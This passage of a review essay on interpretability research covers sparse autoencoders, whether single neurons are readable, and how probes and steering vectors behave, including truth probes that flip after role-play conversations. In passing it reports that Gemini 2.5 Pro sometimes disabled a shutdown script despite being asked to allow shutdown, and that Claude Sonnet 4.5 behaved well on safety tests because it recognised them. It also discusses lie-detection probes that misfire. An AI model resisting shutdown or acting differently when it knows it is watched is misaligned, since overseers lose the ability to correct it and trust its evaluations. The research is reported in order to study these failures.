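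The dictionaries are less stable than a list of a model's own features should be. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model and text learned different features when they began from different random starting points. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 appeared in both versions. Two researchers could therefore describe the same request about Mercury with largely different lists without either making a mistake.

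A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several narrower ones, so that "planet" becomes "rocky planet" and "gas giant". Another problem, absorption, is harder to spot. If a dictionary has one feature for planets and another for the planet Mercury, the Mercury feature's direction can include the planet direction, so that the autoencoder uses one feature instead of two. The planet feature then stays off for texts about Mercury, although it is on for Venus and Mars. A researcher who relied on the planet feature's name would conclude that the model did not represent Mercury as a planet.

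The rebuilt activations, ĥ, also never exactly match the originals, h. Arora and colleagues count the differences, h − ĥ, among the method's main faults, because these "error terms" are uninterpretable. Running the model on the rebuilt activations changes its behaviour. Adding the error back restores the original behaviour, but then part of the explanation is a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret.

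### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then largely stopped. The team explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. It had hoped to produce a readable version of any activation, and had measured its progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations with a given number of features. New designs kept improving that score, but no one could say what an improvement meant or how small the error had to be for the autoencoder to be useful.

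Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, because it would rely on the concept itself and not on accidents of the training examples. This prediction was mostly wrong. Attempts to make models forget chosen knowledge went similarly badly. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests, because it was behaving well on them for that reason. When they steered the model by subtracting a direction from its activations, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering direction.

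The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are powerful for discovering the unexpected, but that someone who already knows what to look for should build a set of examples and study that. For the parent's homework page, this would mean collecting requests about the planet and the metal and training a probe on them. This is a sensible way to find out which Mercury is active, but it doesn't help with the record label if nobody thought of it. A full list of features was supposed to include such overlooked meanings.

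*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest method first, even if that means not looking inside the model at all. In one of its examples, researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down after it asked for the next one. The model sometimes disabled the script that controlled the shutdown, even when instructed "please let us shut you down". After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers guessed that it could not both finish the problems and comply, and that it sometimes put the problems first. When they added a statement that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They had found the context the prompt lacked for that model, task and standard without identifying any features.

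The team did not rule out that a more ambitious approach would eventually succeed, and its members disagreed about how much effort it deserved. In a reply to the piece, one reader objected that people can almost never predict how an important scientific discovery will be useful, so research judged by near-term tasks may miss the most important discoveries. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

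### How neurons got a bad name

The case for sparse autoencoders had always depended on showing that single neurons are a poor guide to a model's features. Anthropic (2023) argued this with a famous example from Inception v1, an image-recognition network, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. If most neurons were polysemantic, a list of neurons would be useless as a list of features.

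The usual explanation was superposition, the overlapping storage that Elhage and colleagues had produced in toy networks. If a network has more features than neurons, it might represent cats and cars with the same neuron only because they rarely appear together. The pairing would then be nearly arbitrary, and researchers would have to separate the features before they could study the network.

But a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores cats as (1, 1) and cars as (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and there are as many neurons as features. Yet the first neuron responds equally to both, because the feature directions are at an angle to the neurons.

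Measuring in the wrong place can also make neurons look worse than they are. Arora and colleagues noticed that earlier comparisons had often used the output of the MLP, after the model has mixed its neurons together. They used the neurons themselves, where the activation function creates a privileged basis. They tested how few parts of Llama 3.1 8B could account for its preference for the grammatical verb, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents".

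They ranked the parts by estimated influence, kept the top ones, and fixed everything else of the same kind at its average value. Suppose the full model prefers the correct verb by a score of 5, and the score drops to 0 when every part is averaged. If the model scores 4.5 with only the chosen parts working, those parts are 90% faithful. They also reversed the test by averaging only the chosen parts, which should destroy the preference if the set is complete. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. With the same ranking method, circuits made of MLP outputs had needed roughly 100 times as many parts as circuits made of neurons. A better ranking method then closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

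This removed one reason for preferring autoencoders, and using neurons directly also avoids reconstruction error and extra training. However, the result does not show that people can understand all 200 neurons, and choosing between two forms of a verb is a far narrower task than writing a page about Mercury.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

The dispute reached a wider public in October 2026 with Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, had helped build the original case against treating single neurons as concepts. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which later layers would recover it. When Cammarata re-examined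 the circuit, he found that no later layer uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit in which a feature seems to spread into unrelated neurons this way.

He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was misread too. He argues that it detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1, an image network, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with more recent improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition predicts. For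 example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large network had several.

That is evidence against arbitrary packing, at least in these networks. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet is older than Inception v1, so Cammarata could also attribute this result to its architecture, but testing that would require retraining the network.

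For language models, he offers preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The audits count each neuron's positive and negative "poles" separately. In many current models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two signs may go with different texts. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that he had started at OpenAI could explain only 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure.

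He thinks much of the apparent muddle is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually responds to a wider range of inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call these inputs unrelated.

The essay drew great enthusiasm and some blunt criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims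 too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true. A visitor to a factory could name nine machines out of ten and still have very little idea how the factory makes a car.

### Removing, describing and predicting neurons

Potts's complaint had more force in October than in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. The paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token.

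They first asked how many neurons matter at any one moment. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, this would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of the neurons can therefore be ignored on any one token, but the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of them, because different neurons are strong on different tokens.

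Average loss can change only slightly even when the loss on some tokens changes a lot. Most tokens in a page about Mercury are easy to predict from the words just before them. If the removed activations included those that kept the page suitable for an eight-year-old, only a few word choices in each paragraph might change, and the average loss would barely change.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's strong activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

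Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers then tested. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the hardest test, which covered only strong activations, a model used the description to estimate a neuron's value token by token. Replacing the neuron's values with these estimates undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

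The 95% is limited evidence that the descriptions are exact, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, nearly any passage about Colorado will stand out from a random one. Passages about Utah or the Rocky Mountains would be a harder test. When a neuron rarely fires, most of the passages the judge flags can also be wrong. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than one in 50 flagged passages would actually activate the neuron. The token-by-token test is more convincing, because a vague description would produce poor estimates.

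Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. Every neuron has one fixed output vector. When the neuron is active, the model multiplies this vector by the neuron's value and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated the vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a vector will make the model more likely to produce.

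One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and also for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name, and judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks as arbitrary as the cat-and-car neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

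Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on the sort of practical task that sparse autoencoders had struggled with. Single neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. So DeepMind's advice also applies to neurons. Anyone who knows which concept to detect and has examples of it should generally train a classifier.

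### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% comes from one model. A research group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied a similar test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token. In every family of dense models, which have no separate experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons nevertheless rose:

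| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, but it has 36 times as many, so it still needs far more of them. On a prompt of a thousand tokens, a reader would have to examine 286 million neuron values to account for everything within the 2.9% margin. Even if each value were perfectly clear, the parent with the homework page would still need a way to tell which of them determine how hard the page is to read.

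inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% depends on what one counts. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer of Goodfire's model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the requirement down to 12%.

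The router may make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert that receives only a narrow range of tokens has few opportunities to respond to anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the effect could be smaller there.

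The test measures how many neurons a model needs, not what those neurons do, so its results don't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neuron poles have one main function. The group plans a separate labelling study to check the 90% figure.

The choice of texts used to study neurons also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation proves its value in unfamiliar situations, and calls for tests on nonsense, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes that an account of a model's insides should predict its behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This is the right comparison for context needs, because a description that says only that a neuron fires on planets adds nothing when the prompt already contains the word "planet".

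### What counts as one thing

Cammarata readily acknowledges that the 90% figure would change if he counted differently. Much depends on his threshold for weak activations. One of his neurons responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. Suppose its value is 10 for the Titanic, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. The neuron has one job with a threshold of 5, two related jobs with a threshold of 2, and three with a threshold of 0.5. If all three are grouped as "early twentieth-century travel", it has one job even at the lowest threshold.

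The choice of name matters as much as the threshold. Cammarata gives the example of similar idioms in two languages, which one person would count as one thing and another as two. He doesn't think the answer matters much, since he cares more about why things share a neuron than about how many there are. His tools have also produced wrong counts. One of them analyzed only earlier words, so it attributed unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

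The 2026 studies count different objects. The "John" neuron would have two jobs if judged by the passages that activate it most strongly, but it has one in Shone and Dunlap's analysis of its output. Tigges and colleagues count groups of connections. They defend this by arguing that inputs which look unrelated may turn out to have something in common once one understands the computation they support. That is fair, but a labeller who looks hard enough can find something in common between almost any two things. A proposed job therefore needs to predict activations on new texts. If "V shape" is the right name for the cat-and-car neuron, the neuron should respond to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, and only weakly to cats whose faces don't form a V.

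If the neuron passes, it responds to only one feature, the V shape, but that feature is not the concept anyone was looking for. People who want to know whether the network has recognised a cat would still have to find out which other neurons combine with this one.

### From readable neurons to a list of features

A model can spread a fact over many neurons that are each interpretable on their own. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons generally represented related concepts. A list with one label per neuron would include the pieces of the fact, but it wouldn't show which pieces belong together or how many are necessary for the model to get the fact right.

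The neurons are also only in the MLPs, not in attention. In the request about Mercury, attention carries the effect of "for an astronomy lesson" to the point where the model starts its answer. A later neuron may then respond to planets, and its description would correctly describe that response, but it wouldn't show how much the phrase had contributed or whether a shorter one would have had the same effect.

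Even people who think neurons are readable expect the residual stream, through which attention and the MLPs communicate, to be hard to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model near full capacity to use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more. Superposition in both places would create too much noise from interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than it saved. She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method for dividing a network's parameters into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons stored features in superposition, one would expect more components than neurons.

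If she is right, Cammarata's evidence and the mathematics of superposition apply to different parts of the same model. Researchers could read what an MLP adds, neuron by neuron, and still be unable to separate the features in the running total that the next attention step uses.

Neurons have one advantage over sparse autoencoders for measurement. Two training runs of an autoencoder can produce different dictionaries for the same model, whereas everyone who downloads the model gets the same neurons, each with a fixed output vector. A neuron's value times that vector is exactly what it adds to the residual stream, so there is no reconstruction error. But this product doesn't measure how much the neuron's contribution changes the text.

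## Experiments on single concepts, and how context changes them

Researchers studying a single concept can train a probe to detect it, then use steering to see whether changing the activations changes the output. This often works on short, isolated texts. It becomes harder when the concept has several reasonable definitions, or when other text comes before the text being studied.

### What probes and steering can show

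A probe is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and token, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples. In the earlier example of a layer with only two numbers, a probe with weights (1, −1) and b = 0 could estimate whether a request is about the planet or the metal. The activations (6, 3) would give a total of 6 − 3 = 3, which converts to a 95% probability that the request is about the planet.

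Steering adds a direction v to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + λv

The later layers receive h′ instead of h, and λ sets the strength of the change. Researchers often calculate v by averaging the activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it.

A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. But when they asked for green's hex value, the code that web pages use for a colour, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A feature that has no effect on one prompt may therefore be needed to answer another correctly.

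Steering tests whether a change in the activations affects the output, but a large λ can produce activations that no real text would. The model's response to those activations may reveal little about how it normally works.

The best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and each is on average 2 higher for true statements than for false ones. Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. If the two vary independently, the best probe direction is (1, 4), because the second number is less noisy. But the average difference is (2, 2). Steering along (1, 4) would mostly change the second number, and would move a false statement's activations to values that true statements rarely produce.

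Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. This kept a direction from scoring better just because it had a larger effect on everything. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain average difference than the best direction for probing. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering also tends to work best in layers before those where probes are most accurate, perhaps because the model's choice of word is not yet fixed there. In one of its models, however, steering worked best in late layers.

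Calculating context needs might therefore require one direction to measure how strongly a request suggests the planet and another to predict how a change would affect the page.

### How the definition of a concept changes the result

The probes of the Othello network show how much the definition of a concept can matter. Lee and colleagues report that the probes were right only 62–75% of the time about whether a piece was black or white. Accuracy reached 99%, at the fourth of seven layers, when the probes instead classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

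The board is the same under both descriptions, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. A linear probe can't make this conversion. Let m be 1 if the piece is "mine" and 0 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and 0 on white's. The piece is black when m and t are equal. A probe for black would need weights that make αm + βt + b positive when (m, t) is (1, 1) or (0, 0), and negative when it is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The two scores that should be positive add up to α + β + 2b, and so do the two that should be negative. No weights can make that sum both positive and negative.

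A researcher who tried only black and white might have concluded that the network didn't represent the board linearly.

Other concepts don't fit on one direction. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, days of the week and months of the year form circles. A circle suits the days because Sunday comes just before Monday, and a straight line would put them at opposite ends. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are spaced evenly around the circle, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that step to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is outside the circle and slightly back towards Wednesday. Moving every day forward by one would require rotating the activations instead of adding a fixed direction. Lee and colleagues also list spirals, which several models use for the numbers in two-digit addition.

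Abstract concepts such as truth can be defined in more ways. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B also worked on the others. These probes did poorly on lies told to please the user and when the user expected a false answer. A probe trained on all the types together worked well on all of them, so the activations contained the information, and the failures came from the choice of training examples.

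The instructions around a statement can also affect how well a probe transfers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) evaluates probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred only weakly to factual statements presented alone. When the prompts also included an instruction to assess whether the statements were true, the average AUROC was 0.96.

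Personality traits raise the problem that Cronbach and Meehl described for psychological tests. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions that change how a model describes its attitude to risk are distinct from those that change the risks it takes. Many of the effects on behaviour also depended on cues about quantity, such as choosing larger amounts. Calling either set of directions "risk-taking" would therefore overstate what the experiment measured.

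### Why steering is unreliable

Steering that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about different behaviours. One set measured a preference for immediate rewards by asking, for example, whether the model would rather have $10 now or $100 in a week.

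To find a steering vector for impatience, Braun gave the model each question twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The vector was the average of 250 such differences. Braun then added it to the activations on 500 new questions and measured whether the impatient answer became more likely relative to the patient one.

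On average across all 36 behaviours, steering had the intended effect, but it made the target answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Braun could partly predict these failures from the training examples. Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is close to both. Differences of (3, 1) and (−2, 0) average to (0.5, 0.5), and adding this moves the second question's activations the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers were far apart along the steering direction.

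Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. The cosine similarity between vectors that different formats produced for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86. Some of this variation arose because Braun recorded the activations before the answer in some formats and at the answer in others, but vectors recorded at the same position also differed considerably. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture many behaviours.

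The effect of adding a steering direction also depends on the prompt. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common type of failure involved prompts whose activations already pointed against the steering direction. It accounted for 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the model family. The study attributes these failures to the model not encoding the concept for those prompts, but activations that point against the direction could also mean that the model encodes the opposite concept.

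### How factual answers change sides during a conversation

A probe that works on isolated questions can give reversed results later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this in Gemma 3 27B.

They began with yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and had a language model rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This kept the number of correct "yes" and "no" answers equal, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". They then gave Gemma each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and recorded the activations at the answer. This let them study how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have chosen.

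A logistic regression learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Lampinen and colleagues summarised its performance on a set of questions with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

For each question q, a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the non-factual answer, and φ is the probe's score before conversion into a probability. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe, on the whole, ranks the false answers as more factual. Because the margin is a sum, large reversals on a few questions can outweigh many questions that have barely changed.

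The first test was a short conversation about "opposite day". The user asked the model to give the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed, including the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three exchanges, the margin on new science questions was negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers flipped in the same way.

The probe might have been measuring which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one, rather than factuality itself. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day conversation, labelling the answers by their real truth in both cases. The new probe had to rely on something that stayed the same when the instructions reversed the expected answer.

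They then tested the refitted probe on two longer conversations, which they gave to Gemma as if it had written them. In one, taken from earlier research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At several points they asked general questions, such as questions about basic science, and questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

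The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for related questions became negative in both conversations. Gemma's answers changed in a similar pattern:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
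| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The "correct" answers about consciousness assume that the model has no experiences, which is open to dispute. This is partly why Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation, where the right answers are less ambiguous.

Replaying someone else's text did not cause the effect, because the results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Stories had much less effect. The factuality margin hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved only a little more after one in which a model with Gemma's name became conscious.

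The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also showed the reversals, though somewhat more weakly, while the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Qwen3 14B flipped on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too unreliably for the longer tests.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, just before the answer, that made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made it more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras. The consciousness conversation caused no such reversal, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

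### What the flip means for construct validity

The refitted probe could identify factual answers to new questions, even when the model had instructions to answer falsely. But after a conversation about chakras, the probe no longer measured whether answers were factual. Lampinen and colleagues present this as a problem of construct validity, because a direction that tracks a concept in one context may not track it in another. They warn that a lie detector built this way could classify false claims as factual.

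The flip does not prove that the model had lost the information about what was true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can score below chance while the truth is still easy to find. The models played a game in which the prompt gave them a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true value and the expected answer were always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either.

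With a version of Gemma 2 9B that always lied to rivals, this probe had a final-layer AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it ranked the true values almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both types of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the secret value, it may have detected only a copy of it. Still, the first probe's near-zero score didn't mean that the truth had disappeared.

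Retraining a probe can also create differences that look like changes in the model. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with different instructions to deceive rivals. For one set of instructions, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on another prompt scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies.

Lampinen and colleagues had already partly accounted for this by including opposite day in the training data. But opposite day separates truth from the expected answer in only one way, and a conversation about chakras may separate them differently. One could test this by training a probe on questions with known answers from several such conversations, then trying it on a new one. If the new probe succeeded, the information about truth would still be there, and the earlier probe would have used the wrong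 direction.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this possibility in a follow-up study, *Representations in Motion*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B either to answer honestly or to lie, and calculated a separate factuality direction for each condition at every layer. The two directions were almost parallel in the earlier layers where true and false statements first separated. They became perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite later on. Probes trained separately in the lying condition could still distinguish true statements from false ones, so the information was still present but in a different direction. The same rotation occurred when the model had to describe left and right from another person's point of view, a task that involves no deception.

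Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause by copying activations from runs where the model lied into honest runs. They copied only the activations of a few attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. This shifted the answers towards lying and produced much of the rotation. The result suggests that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, but it doesn't prove that the rotation produces the lie.

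The same process may not explain Gemma's behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues found the flip as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the network, and found no earlier stage with the original direction.

A probe for the planet in the homework page example, trained on one-line requests, might work well until the parent makes the same request after a long conversation about astrology. The probe would still produce a number, but researchers would have to check what it meant in that context before using it to calculate what the parent should add.

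### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit the idea that the model is playing a role suggested by the conversation. This would explain why the margin can reverse so quickly when the model switches sides in an argument. It also fits another of their tests. After the chakra conversation, the user announced an evaluation, the model criticised its earlier answers, and the margin for questions about chakras moved part of the way back. A lasting change in what the model "believed" would be harder to reconcile with such rapid changes.

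The weak effect of stories also fits this explanation, since writing about a conscious machine is different from speaking as one. But Lampinen and colleagues tested only two stories and a few conversations, which also differed in subject and form. They acknowledge that asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing.

Role-play does not always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, and compared false claims the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false claims the character would have rejected. A system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) was enough to make the model adopt the character's identity in every test, but the truth probe's scores changed little. Even after further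 training on 300 answers in character, the scores for claims the character would have believed moved only about 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

The role still had some effect, though a much smaller one than the reversals in Gemma. For all 15 characters, false claims that the character would have believed had higher truth scores under the system prompt than false claims the character would have rejected.

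The results may differ because Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues measured the model's own answers. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the claims into the model's turn. The difference could instead come from the models, the probes, the kinds of claims, or the use of a long conversation rather than a character description.

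Role-play reasonably describes what Gemma was doing, but it doesn't fully explain why the probe flipped, because Llama also played a role and its probe barely changed. A better explanation would have to predict which roles flip a probe.

### Relations between concepts that stay stable

Other research seems to show the opposite. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the relations between concepts in a model stay much the same across contexts.

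Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the matching words, as in a reverse dictionary. For example, "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should produce "moon". As context, they placed examples pairing other descriptions with words before each description, and they varied the number and choice of examples.

For each context, they measured how similar the activations were for every pair of objects and put the results in a table. They then calculated the correlation between tables from different contexts. A high correlation means that objects with similar activations in one context tend to have similar activations in the other. The table from one example had a correlation of 0.800 with the table from 120 examples. With 24 examples the correlation was 0.970, and adding more made little difference. Accuracy on the task rose with the correlation,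 from 79.5% to 89.5%.

Correct examples could also overcome misleading context. When the only example paired the description being tested with an arbitrary symbol, the model copied the symbol. As Xu and colleagues added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word.

These findings are consistent with the flips because the two methods measure different things. A table of similarities can stay the same while a probe's result reverses. Take two activations, (3, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 5. Reversing the sign of the first entry in both gives (−3, 1) and (−2, −1). Their dot product is still 5 and the angle between them is unchanged, but a probe that reads only the first entry now gives −3 and −2 instead of 3 and 2.

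Lampinen and colleagues did not find a complete reversal of this kind, because only the related questions changed position. A table containing both general and related questions would therefore have to change somewhat. But the table would combine thousands of dimensions, and a change along one of them might have little effect on the overall correlation.

The two studies also used very different contexts. All of Xu and colleagues' examples came from the same dictionary task, and none prompted the model to adopt a new view of the moon. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately chose conversations that would change the answers. In Gemma, "moon" could stay closer to "star" than to "hammer" throughout the chakra conversation even as the model's answers about chakras reversed.

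Stable relations between concepts would help researchers build a list of concepts, because they would not have to map the differences between planets and metals again for every prompt. They would still need another measurement to find out whether a particular prompt had activated the concept of Mercury the planet or mercury the metal, and how strongly.

### Tracing the effect of one sentence

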